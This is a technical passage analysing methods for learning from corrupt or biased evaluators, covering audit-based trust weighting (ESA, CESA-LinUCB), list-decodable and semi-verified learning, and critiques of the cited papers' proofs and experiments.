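Ghasemi and Crowley state this result for contextual bandits, with a factor of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Their proof has a gap, but the result still holds. In their construction, the liars outnumber the honest sources and report the same thing in both worlds. The two groups disagree in one world, but in the other the liars' reports happen to be true, so everyone agrees and the learner can tell the worlds apart. The proof works if there are instead as many liars as honest sources, the liars report the opposite of the truth in each world, and all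 other sources are uninformative, as in the table.

Learning is sometimes possible even when most sources are corrupt. If three sources are honest, one is reversed and six guess at random, the agreement methods for annotators can still pick out the honest ones, because accurate sources outweigh reversed ones. In the table, the two kinds balance exactly. Learning becomes impossible when the learner can't rule out a coordinated group of liars as large as the honest group.

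There may also be more than one such group. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes dishonest raters who behave exactly like the honest ones, except that they have shuffled the items. If 20% of raters are honest, the other 80% can form four groups of the same size, leaving the learner with five equally credible rankings.

### A short list of answers and a few verified points

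A single audit can break the tie if it shows for certain which answer is better, but noisy audits must be repeated. Suppose each audit of answer A returns 1 with a probability equal to A's true reward, and 0 otherwise. Telling a true reward of 0.6 from one of 0.4 with 95% reliability then takes about 65 audits. If the learner audits 5% of rounds, and the disputed situations make up 10% of rounds, it needs about 13,000 rounds to collect that many audits of disputed situations.

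*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies how few checked data points a learner needs. In its setting, a share $\alpha$ of the data points are real and the rest can be anything. A list-decodable learner uses only these data and outputs a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. A semi-verified learner also receives a few points known to be real, and outputs a single answer.

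The list can be short because false data have only two options. They can resemble the real data, in which case they do little harm, or they can differ, in which case they form separate clusters. A cluster that could be the real data must contain a share $\alpha$ of all the points, so there are at most $1/\alpha$ such clusters that don't overlap. For example, suppose the learner wants the mean of real data whose standard deviation is at most $\sigma$ in every direction. Charikar and colleagues produce a list of order $1/\alpha$ candidates, and prove that one of them is within order

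$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

of the true mean. If at least 51% of the points are real, one candidate is enough.

Choosing among $m$ candidates takes only about $\log m$ verified points. If each verified point has an even chance of ruling out any given wrong candidate, nine points leave less than a 1% chance that any of four wrong candidates survives, and 14 points are enough for 99. The two kinds of learning are closely related, because a learner that needs $k$ verified points can also produce a list. It draws about $(1/\alpha)^k$ sets of $k$ points from the untrusted data and computes an answer from each set. At least one set is likely to contain only real points.

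The verified points select a candidate but don't improve it, so the final answer is only as good as the best one on the list. For normally distributed data, any list whose length is polynomial in $1/\alpha$ must have an error of at least order $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$ standard deviations. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that longer lists can do better. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, the list needs a length of

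$$L = \exp\Big(\Theta\Big(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\Big)$$

and the learner then needs about $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ verified points to choose from it. The table shows what this means when a quarter of the data are real, ignoring constants. The last column is the number of verified points the learner would need if it simply averaged them and ignored the untrusted data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

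| Error $\varepsilon$ | Candidates on the list | Verified points | Verified points without other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 31 | $4d$ |
| 0.1 | about $10^{83}$ | 19,200 | $100d$ |

So the untrusted data reduce the number of verified points needed only if there are more than about 8 dimensions in the first case, or 192 in the second. The second list is also far too long for any computer to go through. In practice, mostly corrupt data and a few audits can give a rough answer, but high accuracy takes many more audits and far more computation.

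### Choosing a group of raters to believe

Steinhardt and colleagues apply the same idea to raters. Each rater scores a random selection of items, and a manager who wants to find the best fraction $\beta$ of the items also scores a few. Most pairs of raters have no items in common, so the method can't compare them directly. Instead, it estimates which items each rater would rank highest by finding a solution in which many raters share the same preferences. The reliable raters form one large cluster, and the manager picks the cluster that best matches their own scores.

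If the chosen items may be worse than the best ones by $\varepsilon$ on average, the manager needs to score on the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

items, where $\alpha$ is the share of reliable raters. This doesn't grow with the number of raters. Each rater must score on the order of $1/(\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4)$ items, which is much more demanding. With 40% reliable raters, a target of the top half and a tolerance of 0.2, the manager scores about 160 items and every rater about 20,000, before constants. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the raters' share of the work is probably higher than necessary.

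The manager scores items only after all the raters have finished. Dishonest raters therefore don't know which items the manager will check, so they can't answer honestly on those alone.

A learner needs much less checking if some sources never make mistakes. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) assume that a share $\alpha$ of labellers are perfect and the others may do anything. They prove that a learner needs at most $2/\alpha$ correct labels from an expert. When $\alpha$ is 0.4, one such label is enough.

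If 40% of labellers are always right and we ignore sampling error, a wrong label can get at most 60% of the votes, so any label that gets more than 60% must be correct. If neither label gets more than 60% on some example, the learner asks the expert about it and drops every labeller who was wrong. That removes at least 40% of the labellers, so perfect ones make up at least 0.4/0.6 = 67% of those who remain, and a majority vote is always right from then on.

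*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) relaxes the assumption that honest workers are perfect by allowing them to make random mistakes. Even if most workers are adversarial, the learner needs only a constant number of verified labels. But an honest worker must be fairly reliable on every example. Checking one of a source's reports is informative about its other reports only if the source behaves similarly on them.

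### Reducing trust after failed audits

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, use audits to adjust trust while a learner trains. Their method, Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), starts with an equal global trust weight for each evaluator. In every step, the learner trains on the weighted average of the evaluators' reports. With a small probability $p$, it also audits the step by comparing each report $y_m$ with a known value $z$. It then updates the weights:

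$$w_m \leftarrow \frac{w_m\, e^{-\eta |y_m - z|}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta |y_j - z|}}$$

Here $\eta$ sets how strongly the learner penalizes a discrepancy. Ghasemi and Crowley call the known values "axioms", and their examples include safety rules, physical constants and logical facts.

Their convergence result assumes that every biased evaluator's average discrepancy exceeds every honest evaluator's by at least some $\gamma > 0$. Each audit then shrinks the ratio of biased to honest weight by a factor of about $e^{-\eta\gamma}$. If there are $B$ biased and $H$ honest evaluators, the total weight on biased ones after $n$ audits is at most about

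$$\frac{B}{H}\, e^{-\eta\gamma n}$$

The paper's version of this bound uses the number of steps $t$ in place of $n$. But the weights change only in audited steps, so $n$ is about $pt$. If the learner audits a tenth of its steps, trust converges ten times more slowly than the paper's formula implies. The table shows the weight on eight biased evaluators out of ten when $\eta = 0.5$, $p = 0.1$ and the gap is exactly 1 at every audit.

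| Audits | Steps, on average | Weight on biased evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 30 | 47% |
| 6 | 60 | 17% |
| 12 | 120 | 1% |

The size of the corrupt majority has little effect on how many audits the learner needs. If 98% of the evaluators were biased instead of 80%, the learner would need 17 audits instead of 12 to bring the biased evaluators' weight down to 1%.

However, ESA needs at least one honest evaluator. Ghasemi and Crowley report that when every evaluator is biased, ESA discounts all of them and falls back on a random policy. But the update they give would instead move all the weight to whichever evaluator disagreed least with the audits, because the weights always add up to 1 and so can't all go to zero. The weights also never become negative, so ESA ignores a consistently reversed evaluator whose answers TriTrust-PBRL would have used.

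### Tests with 80% biased evaluators

The first test used a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth 20, four lava tiles worth −50 each, and a "candy" tile worth no more than an ordinary step. Four-fifths of the evaluators reported 10 for the candy and only −1 for lava. The audit checked only for lava and returned −50 whenever the learner stepped on it. A biased evaluator's report of −1 is then off by 49, so with $\eta = 0.5$ a single audit multiplies that evaluator's weight by $e^{-24.5}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-11}$.

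Learners that used the mean or the median of the reports pursued the candy. ESA briefly did badly, then identified the false reports about lava and learned to reach the goal.

In the second test, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper had to move forward, but eight of its ten evaluators penalised any movement. A learner that averaged the reports stood still. ESA learned to hop at a speed above 2, about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. The paper is unclear about how much information the audits gave ESA. One part describes a check that the robot is making progress when it exerts itself, but the table of settings lists the true reward. If the table is right, then in about a tenth of its steps ESA received the exact quantity it was supposed to maximise.

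Ghasemi and Crowley also used a bandit with ten arms and ten evaluators, and averaged the results over 20 runs of 5,000 steps. When 80% of the evaluators were biased, ESA's regret grew sublinearly. Regret grew linearly with Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates evaluators' reliability from how much they agree, and the method did no better than plain averaging.

They then varied the share of biased evaluators. Dawid–Skene worked very well at 20%, was already getting worse at 40%, and had linear regret at 60%. ESA did well throughout this range. With no biased evaluators, ESA had slightly more regret than Dawid–Skene, and with 100% biased, every method failed. We would expect this, since agreement is evidence of the truth only while honest evaluators dominate, and ESA needs just one honest evaluator plus the audits.

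ESA's regret in the bandit also stayed sublinear when the audits were very noisy, though it rose with the noise. But the tests don't include a learner that uses only the audits. Auditing a tenth of the 5,000 steps gives 500 checks, or 50 for each arm if the learner spreads them evenly. If each check estimates an arm's true reward, these checks might be enough to find a good arm without any evaluators. The results show that audits can overcome a corrupt majority, but not how much the evaluators' reports add to the audits.

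### Lies that the audits miss

Ghasemi and Crowley claim that ESA also defeats strategic liars, who adjust their reports to keep the learner's trust. By their theorem, an evaluator whose bias exceeds $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the average error of the audit, loses its influence exponentially fast. The proof uses the fact that an honest evaluator misses the audited value by $\sigma$ on average, while one with a bias of $\delta$ misses it by at least $\delta - \sigma$, which exceeds $\sigma$ when $\delta > 2\sigma$. In a simulation where liars could adjust their bias to gain influence, the bias fell to nearly zero.

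The theorem assumes that the audit is an unbiased estimate of the whole true reward. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghasemi and Crowley stress that it isn't. They describe the audit as a spot-check on simple constraints, and say the learner uses it because the full reward is too complex to specify.

The grid shows why this matters. Its audit covers only lava, and it caught the biased evaluators only because they lied about lava as well as candy. Suppose they had reported −50 for lava, like the honest evaluators, and lied only about the candy. They would have passed every audit and kept 80% of the weight. The learner's estimate of the candy would have stayed at

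$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-0.1) = 7.98$$

The plain average gives the same value, and the learner that used that average went for the candy. A strategic liar would therefore tell the truth wherever the learner can check and lie everywhere else.

Even an audit of the whole reward can favor some liars over honest evaluators, because ESA measures the size of each discrepancy and so penalizes noise as well as bias. Suppose honest reports have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the audit has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An honest report then differs from the audit by 0.18 on average. Now suppose a liar knows the true rewards, always overstates one answer's reward by exactly 0.15, and reports the rest truthfully, without noise. The liar's reports differ from the audit by only 0.16 on average for that answer and by even less for the others, so the liar gains weight at the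 expense of the honest evaluators. If two answers have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.60, raising the first by 0.15 reverses their order.

The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes honest reports have no noise. Comparing each evaluator's average signed error on each kind of answer would identify the liar, since honest errors cancel out while a constant bias remains. This requires auditing the same kind of answer repeatedly.

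Audits must also be outside the liars' control. If the liars can corrupt both the audits and the reports, the two worlds become indistinguishable again. Ghasemi and Crowley's paper on contextual bandits excludes corrupted audits from its scope.

### Inferring reliability from the learner's own behaviour

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, try to do without audits. Their Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework estimates how far to trust an experience from the way learning unfolds. A monitor tracks how much the policy changes between updates, how consistently it prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. Every 1,000 steps, the method sorts recent experience into a stable and an unstable cluster. The trust $w(u)$ in an experience $u$ is the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable cluster, and it scales the learner's update:

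$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, w(u)\, \nabla L(u;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the learner's parameters and $L$ is its usual loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one test, each reward had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random value. In another, rewards were replaced only in certain states.

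| Corruption | PPO, average return | PPO with trust, average return |
|---|---|---|
| Any state | 805 | 854 |
| Certain states only | 1,054 | 1,914 |

The gain in the first row is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was above 100 for both methods. The worst result improved more clearly, from 383 to 634.

But the first test involves noise more than bias. Replacing 30% of rewards at random shrinks the average difference between any two behaviours by 30% and leaves their order unchanged, so ordinary PPO could still find the best behaviour, given enough experience. Corruption in certain states is harder to handle because it can change which behaviour looks best. Even then, random rewards fluctuate more than true ones, so their effect may be detectable in how the policy changes.

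Another experiment inverted every reward for the first 30% of training and then switched to the true rewards. Trust started low and rose after the switch. A new policy changes a lot in any case, so the low initial trust might not mean that the method detected the false rewards. Trust also built up only gradually in a run with unbiased noise, where there was nothing false to detect.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the framework as a diagnostic on a network learning to recognise handwritten digits. For the first 30% of training, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The network later reached about 98% accuracy on correct labels. Its uncertainty, measured at each step, separated the mislabelled phase from the clean one with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But uncertainty normally falls as a network learns, so the score may partly reflect the difference between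 early and late training.

None of these tests included feedback that was consistently false throughout training, and the two-worlds argument shows why such feedback would defeat the method. Suppose a fault inverts a robot's reward at every step. Its policy, uncertainty and trust weights will then change exactly as they would in a robot with the opposite task and an accurate reward. The monitor can't distinguish the two robots because everything it measures depends only on the rewards, which are identical for both.

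Zhang and colleagues accept part of this. They don't claim that their signals are enough against an adaptive adversary, whose false feedback may leave no useful trace in how the learner behaves. Their method assumes that false feedback makes learning less stable than true feedback does. That is plausible for a faulty sensor that returns random values, but much less so for evaluators who all flatter the learner in the same way, because their reports are consistent and easy to learn from.

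## Evaluators honest in some contexts and biased in others

Suppose five evaluators answer yes-or-no questions for a learner. Nine in ten questions belong to context A, such as arithmetic, and the rest belong to context B, such as politics. Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 are right 95% of the time in A but only 10% of the time in B, where they usually repeat what the user already believes. Evaluators 4 and 5 are right 75% of the time in both. Within each context, the evaluators' errors are independent.

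Over all questions, evaluators 1 to 3 are right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5% of the time, which gives each a log-odds weight of 1.86. Evaluators 4 and 5 each get 1.10. With these weights, any three evaluators outvote the other two, so the weighted vote always agrees with a simple majority. The table compares the weighted vote with other ways of weighting the same answers.

| Weighting | Right in A | Right in B | Right overall |
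|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators 1 to 3 only | 99.3% | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| Global log-odds weights | 98.8% | 16.3% | 90.6% |
| Double weight for evaluators 4 and 5 | 93.5% | 57.3% | 89.9% |
| Evaluator 4 only | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Separate log-odds weights in A and B | 99.3% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

The vote is usually wrong about politics, but this is not apparent from its overall accuracy of 91%. Shifting weight towards evaluators 4 and 5 adds correct answers in B but loses about as many in A. Separate weights for A and B avoid this trade-off. In B, evaluators 1 to 3 each get a weight of −2.20, so the learner reverses their answers.

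Estimating the global weights from agreement would make the vote less accurate in B. Evaluators 1 to 3 agree with one another on about 90% of questions, partly because they make the same mistakes in B. The agreement formula for three annotators therefore puts their accuracy at 94.5% instead of 86.5%. With that estimate, evaluators 4 and 5 have no effect on the vote, which is right only 2.8% of the time in B.

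Audits don't help if the learner uses them to adjust one weight per evaluator, as ESA does. Nine audits in ten fall in context A, so evaluators 1 to 3 fail 13.5% of their audits while evaluators 4 and 5 fail 25%. With ESA's update and $\eta = 0.5$, evaluator 4 would typically have about 0.3% of evaluator 1's weight after 100 audits. More audits would shift even more weight to the evaluators who mislead the learner about politics. ESA's convergence result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every biased evaluator disagrees with the audits more than every honest one.

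Ghasemi and Crowley mention in their ESA paper that an evaluator may become lazy or sycophantic in specific regions. They propose updating the evaluator's weight throughout training. That could work if the learner saw long runs of questions from one context, but not if arithmetic and politics questions arrive in random order.

### Why no sublinear budget covers contextual bias

If a source's reports are off by $b$ in situations that make up a share $\mu$ of rounds, its total error after $T$ rounds is about $\mu b T$. Suppose evaluator 1 should be right 95% of the time in B as well. Its probability of a correct answer is then 0.85 too low in a tenth of rounds, which adds 0.085 per round to the total error on average. The table compares this total with two budgets that grow more slowly than $T$.

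| Rounds $T$ | Total error | Budget of $\sqrt T$ | Budget of $T^{0.9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 | 10 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 850 | 100 | 3,981 |
| 1,000,000 | 85,000 | 1,000 | 251,189 |

The total error grows by 0.085 per round, so it exceeds $\sqrt T$ after 138 rounds and $T^{0.9}$ after about 50 billion. It eventually exceeds any sublinear budget, because such a budget divided by the number of rounds falls towards zero.

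A budget proportional to $T$ would cover the error, but the guarantees would no longer be useful. *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) gives an algorithm for linear contextual bandits whose regret is of order $d\sqrt T + d^{3/2}C$ without knowing $C$. If $C = 0.085T$ and there are four features ($d = 4$), the second term is $0.68T$. With six features it is about $1.25T$, which is more than a learner can lose when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Giving each source its own budget, as Shi and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem, because $\omega$ and their bound would both grow in proportion to $K$. The $\omega\sqrt K$ loss that they attribute to equal pooling would grow even faster.

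These guarantees are pessimistic because they cover an adversary that could use its budget of 850 wherever it did the most damage, while evaluator 1 errs only about politics. A learner that detected this could still use evaluator 1 for arithmetic.

### How CESA-LinUCB learns where to trust

In March 2026, Ghasemi and Crowley's paper on contextual social bandits presented a method for learning from evaluators who are honest in some contexts and biased in others. The method, CESA-LinUCB (Contextual Epistemic Source Alignment with a linear upper confidence bound), uses a linear model of the reward for each action and another model for each evaluator that predicts the contexts in which that evaluator is reliable.

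At the start of a round the learner sees a context $x$, a list of $d$ numbers. Its trust in evaluator $m$ is

$$\hat w_m(x) = \sigma(\phi_m \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\phi_m$ is a list of weights to learn. The learner then picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward, as in an ordinary linear bandit, and every evaluator scores that action.

With probability $p$, the learner also audits the round. The audit returns $z = 1$ if the chosen action is good and $z = 0$ if it isn't. The learner sets $\ell_m$ to 1 if evaluator $m$'s score was close to $z$ and to 0 otherwise, and takes one gradient step on the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions:

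$$\phi_m \leftarrow \phi_m + \eta\,(\ell_m - \hat w_m(x))\,x$$

For example, let $x = (1, 1)$ for arithmetic and $x = (1, -1)$ for politics, with $\eta = 1$. The evaluator in the table passes its audits on arithmetic and fails those on politics.

| After | $\phi_m$ | Trust on arithmetic | Trust on politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One arithmetic audit | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
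| One politics audit as well | (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A second audit of each | (0, 1.54) | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The first number in each context is always 1, so its weight acts as a general level of trust. With only that number, the model would be a global trust weight, equal to 0.47 after one pass and one failure. The constant is necessary, though the paper doesn't mention it. Without it, the trust scores in opposite contexts $x$ and $-x$ would add up to 1, so no evaluator could be trusted everywhere or distrusted everywhere.

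The last step updates the reward models. For each action $a$, the learner chooses the reward weights $\theta_a$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_m \hat w_{\tau,m}\,(y_{\tau,m} - \theta_a \cdot x_\tau)^2 + \lambda\,\|\theta_a\|^2$$

over the rounds $\tau$ in which it picked that action. An evaluator with a trust of 0.82 thus counts about 4.6 times as much as one with a trust of 0.18. Each report enters the sum with the trust score from its own round. The algorithm doesn't go back and change that score when later audits show it was wrong.

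Trust in this model lies between 0 and 1, so the learner can ignore an evaluator in some contexts but never reverse its answers. In the example with five evaluators, the learner could at best ignore evaluators 1 to 3 on politics and rely on the other two, which would make it right 75% of the time in B. A learner that can use negative weights reaches 97%.

Trust also applies to whole contexts rather than individual actions, so an evaluator counts as reliable in a context only if its bias is small for every action there. A reviewer who inflates one restaurant's scores but is honest about all the others would therefore count as unreliable whenever that restaurant is an option.

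### The price of trusting and distrusting wrongly

If the learner trusts a biased evaluator, its reward estimates become biased, and more data don't remove the bias. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that regret then grows linearly, provided the bias shifts the estimate in a direction that the context features can express. If the learner distrusts an honest evaluator, it loses only data. Keeping a share $\rho$ of the usable evidence raises the regret to order $d\sqrt{T/\rho}$, so discarding three-quarters of the evidence doubles the regret.

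They recommend a cautious threshold for trust on these grounds, but the argument has two limits. First, the factor $\rho$ is an average over all contexts, and a learner that distrusts everyone on politics gets no evidence about politics. It must then extend its model of arithmetic to politics, which works only if the same weights apply. Second, false trust causes linear regret only if it persists. A bias of 0.4 in the first 500 reports on an action shifts their average by 0.4, but 9,500 subsequent honest reports on the same action reduce the shift to 0.02.

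*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) studies a similar choice between a cheap, fallible labeller and an expensive, accurate one. The learner trains a classifier to predict where the cheap labeller will be wrong, and buys the expensive label only there. If the classifier wrongly predicts that the two labellers agree, a false label goes unnoticed, so training penalises that mistake more heavily than wrongly predicting that they disagree.

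### Identical reports in the lower bound

The lower bound that Ghasemi and Crowley state for learners without audits is the two-worlds result of the previous section, with a regret proportional to $\mu\Delta T$. Here $\mu$ is the share of rounds in the disputed contexts and $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two actions there. An example shows how serious the flaw in the printed proof is. With ten evaluators, two of them honest, and $\Delta = 0.2$, the average scores for the first of two actions are:

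| | First action is better | Second action is better |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of the first action | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Two honest evaluators | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Eight biased evaluators | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of all ten | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The average of all ten evaluators' reports differs between the worlds. The proof relies on randomly assigning the honest and biased roles to hide this difference, but random assignment doesn't change the average. If each report has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, then after 40 tries of the first action, the gap of 0.04 is four times the standard deviation of the average.

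The proof still fails if the biased evaluators contradict the truth in both worlds, because eight of the ten would then report 0.40 in one world and 0.60 in the other. The role-swap argument repairs the proof by using equally large groups of honest and lying evaluators.

The repaired argument needs this arrangement only in the disputed contexts. Even if all ten evaluators are perfectly honest everywhere else, the learner still can't tell which of them to believe about politics. A good record on arithmetic is evidence of reliability on politics only if the learner has some reason to expect reliability to carry over.

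### What wrongly trusted reports do later

The upper bound says that, with audits, the regret of CESA-LinUCB is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}} + d\sqrt T + \epsilon T$$

up to logarithms. The VC dimension $d_{VC}$ measures how complicated the boundary between trustworthy and untrustworthy contexts may be, and it is $d+1$ if the boundary is flat. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest bias that still counts as reliable.

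After $t$ rounds the learner has made about $pt$ audits, and the proof uses a standard result in learning theory to bound the learner's chance of misjudging an evaluator in a new context by order $\sqrt{d_{VC}/(pt)}$. Summing this bound over all $T$ rounds gives at most about $\sqrt{T d_{VC}/p}$ rounds in which the learner trusts an evaluator it shouldn't. The learner loses at most 1 in each of these rounds, which accounts for the first term. For the other rounds, the proof uses the ordinary analysis of a linear bandit with small errors.

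That second part treats the estimator as if it contained only reports from the rounds without false trust, but the algorithm puts every report into the estimator and never removes any. Suppose the learner wrongly trusts a biased group for its first 100 tries of the best action, and the group scores the action far too low. The proof counts this as a loss of 100. But the learner now has a low estimate with a narrow confidence interval, so it seldom tries the action again and gets few honest reports to correct the estimate. It can keep losing reward long after it has learned to distrust the group.

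A small number of such reports can be enough to control a learner's choices. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites a 2020 result in which an attacker makes an unprotected linear contextual bandit choose an action the attacker wants in nearly every round, using corruption that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$. With 10,000 rounds, 20 features and audits in 5% of rounds, the first term of the bound allows about 2,050 rounds of false trust, while the logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.

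Changing the algorithm could probably repair the proof. The wrongly trusted reports amount to a corruption budget of about $C = \sqrt{T d_{VC}/p}$, which the learner can calculate in advance, apart from constants. The uncertainty weights of He and colleagues would then limit the added regret to order $dC$. The total regret would still be sublinear, but the first term would be $d$ times larger. With 20 features and 5% audits, ignoring constants, the printed bound falls below the trivial bound of $T$ after about 1,640 rounds, while the repaired bound does so only after about 185,000. The same reasoning suggests that the last term should be $d\epsilon T$.

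The count of wrongly trusted rounds has a smaller gap. The count includes every round in which an untrustworthy evaluator's trust score exceeds $\epsilon$, but the learning result only establishes which side of the boundary a context falls on. In the example with arithmetic and politics, the trust score on politics after four audits was 0.18, which is on the correct side of 0.5 but far above a tolerance of, say, 0.05. Rounding the trust scores to 0 or 1 would fix this.

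### How the cost depends on the audit rate

The first term is proportional to $1/\sqrt p$, so the learner needs four times as many audits to halve it. Ghasemi and Crowley claim that their lower bound matches this rate. In the lower bound, the learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ audits of the disputed contexts to find out which world it is in, and it waits about $1/(\Delta^2 p\mu)$ rounds for them. It loses about $\mu\Delta$ per round in the meantime, so the total loss is of order

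$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2 p \mu} \times \mu\Delta = \frac{1}{\Delta p}$$

With a gap of 0.2 and audits in 5% of rounds, the lower bound is 100 regardless of the length of the run. The upper bound grows with $\sqrt T$ and depends differently on $p$.

The two rates agree only if the gap shrinks as the run gets longer. If $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{p\mu T}$, the loss of $1/(\Delta p)$ becomes $\sqrt{\mu T/p}$. When the disputed contexts make up 10% of rounds, the gap is 0.14 and the loss is about 141 over 10,000 rounds, while over a million rounds the gap is 0.014 and the loss is about 1,414. The claim is therefore defensible if the worst problem is chosen separately for each run length, but wrong for any fixed problem. The paper's proof hides this difference by treating $1/\Delta^2$ as a constant.

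Research on learners that must pay for labels distinguishes the two cases. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, consider a forecaster that combines the predictions of $N$ experts over $n$ rounds and sees only $m$ of the correct answers. They cite a worst-case lower bound on its regret of order

$$n\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N-1)}{m}}$$

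If the learner sees a share $p$ of the answers over $n$ rounds, then $m = pn$ and the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{n/p}$, the same rate as in the upper bound for CESA-LinUCB. But when one expert beats all the others by at least $\Delta$ in every round, the forecaster needs only about $\sqrt n/\Delta^2$ answers. For a million rounds and $\Delta = 0.2$, that is 25,000 answers, or 2.5% of rounds.

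The paper's own assumptions also suggest fewer wrongly trusted rounds. Under them, the true boundary belongs to the class the learner searches, and each audit is correct about an evaluator with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin. If the learner fits the best boundary to all its audits, standard theory then gives a misjudgement rate that falls like $d_{VC}/(pt)$, without the square root. Over a million rounds, there would be about 5,800 wrongly trusted rounds instead of 20,500, again ignoring constants and further logarithms.

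The kind of audit matters too. CESA-LinUCB learns only whether the action it took was good. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies queries that reveal the best action before the learner chooses. If the learner gets feedback in only $k$ rounds, the usual regret is of order $T/\sqrt k$, and with these queries it is of order

$$\min\Big(\frac{T}{\sqrt k},\ \frac{T^2}{k^2}\Big)$$

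With 1,000 queries in 10,000 rounds, this lowers the figure from 316 to 100. With 100 queries it makes no difference.

### Tests with liars and yes-men

Ghasemi and Crowley tested CESA-LinUCB on a simulated bandit with 20 features, five actions and ten evaluators. Two evaluators were honest. Three were contextual liars, who reported truthfully in half of the context space and inverted the reward in the other half. The other five were yes-men, who gave every action a score of about 1.

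CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100, while an ordinary linear bandit that used all the reports had linear regret. A version that used the median of the reports also had linear regret and did worse than the ordinary one. As intended, the trust scores ended up giving honest evaluators most of the weight and yes-men very little, while the liars' weight varied with the context.

Ghasemi and Crowley explain the median's failure by the biased majority. A simple calculation agrees only in part. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and inverting a reward $R$ means reporting $1-R$. Without noise, the aggregates would be:

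| True reward of the action | Mean, truthful half | Median, truthful half | Mean, lying half | Median, lying half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

In the lying half, the worse action has the higher mean and both actions have the same median, so by this calculation the median should do no worse than the mean. The result could come from noise, which the calculation leaves out, or from the learner fitting a single linear model across both halves. Reporting regret separately for each half would show where each learner went wrong, but the paper doesn't do this.

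A more serious limitation is that two of the evaluators are honest in every context. If audits can identify them, a single global trust weight for each evaluator is enough, because the learner could rely on those two everywhere and ignore the rest. Contextual trust would add only the liars' reports from the half of contexts where they are truthful, which raises the average number of usable reports per round from 2 to 3.5. By the paper's formula for discarded data, losing those extra reports would increase the regret by about a third. The tests include no learner that combines audits with global weights, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from making trust depend on context.

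A better test would make every evaluator unreliable in part of the space. Five evaluators could give false feedback in one half and the other five in the other half. Because each would be reliable half the time, the global weights would all be equal, and only a learner that estimated where each evaluator was reliable could do well.

The paper lists another useful comparison, a learner that ignores the evaluators and learns only from the audits, but its discussion of the results gives no figure for this learner. There is some reason to expect CESA-LinUCB to beat it, because each audit gives information about all ten evaluators but only one of the five actions. With 250 audits, CESA-LinUCB has 250 labels to fit the 20 numbers in each evaluator's trust model, while the audit-only learner has an average of 50 labels to fit the 20 numbers for each action's reward.

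The yes-men are also harder to detect than the results suggest. Suppose the learner picks a good action with a true reward of 0.8, so the audit returns 1. A yes-man's report of 1 is then closer to the audit result than an honest evaluator's report of 0.8. An audit counts against the yes-man only when the learner picks a bad action. A learner that picks good actions 95% of the time would get only about 12 such audits out of 250, and the assumption that audits are usually right about an evaluator would then fail for half the panel. The damage is limited because giving every action the same score mostly shrinks the differences between actions without changing their order.

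Ghasemi and Crowley then varied the audit rate. Below about 1%, the trust models didn't settle. Performance improved steeply up to about 5% and hardly at all beyond that, so they suggest that auditing one round in 20 is sufficient. They see this as consistent with a cost proportional to $1/\sqrt p$. That formula has no threshold, however, and it predicts that going from 5% to 20% should halve the cost of limited audits. The levelling off makes sense if another term of the bound has taken over by then. Over 5,000 rounds, the length they used when varying the number of features, the terms are:

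| Audit rate | Audits | $\sqrt{T d_{VC}/p}$ | $d\sqrt T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 3,240 | 1,414 |
| 5% | 250 | 1,449 | 1,414 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 725 | 1,414 |

The bound's two terms are about equal at an audit rate of 5%. This may be a coincidence, since the bound leaves out constants and its total is far above the regret of about 100 in the main test. The failure below 1% is easier to explain, because 50 audits are very few for fitting 20 numbers per evaluator. The 5% figure is specific to this simulation, and a problem with more features or a smaller disputed region would need a different rate.

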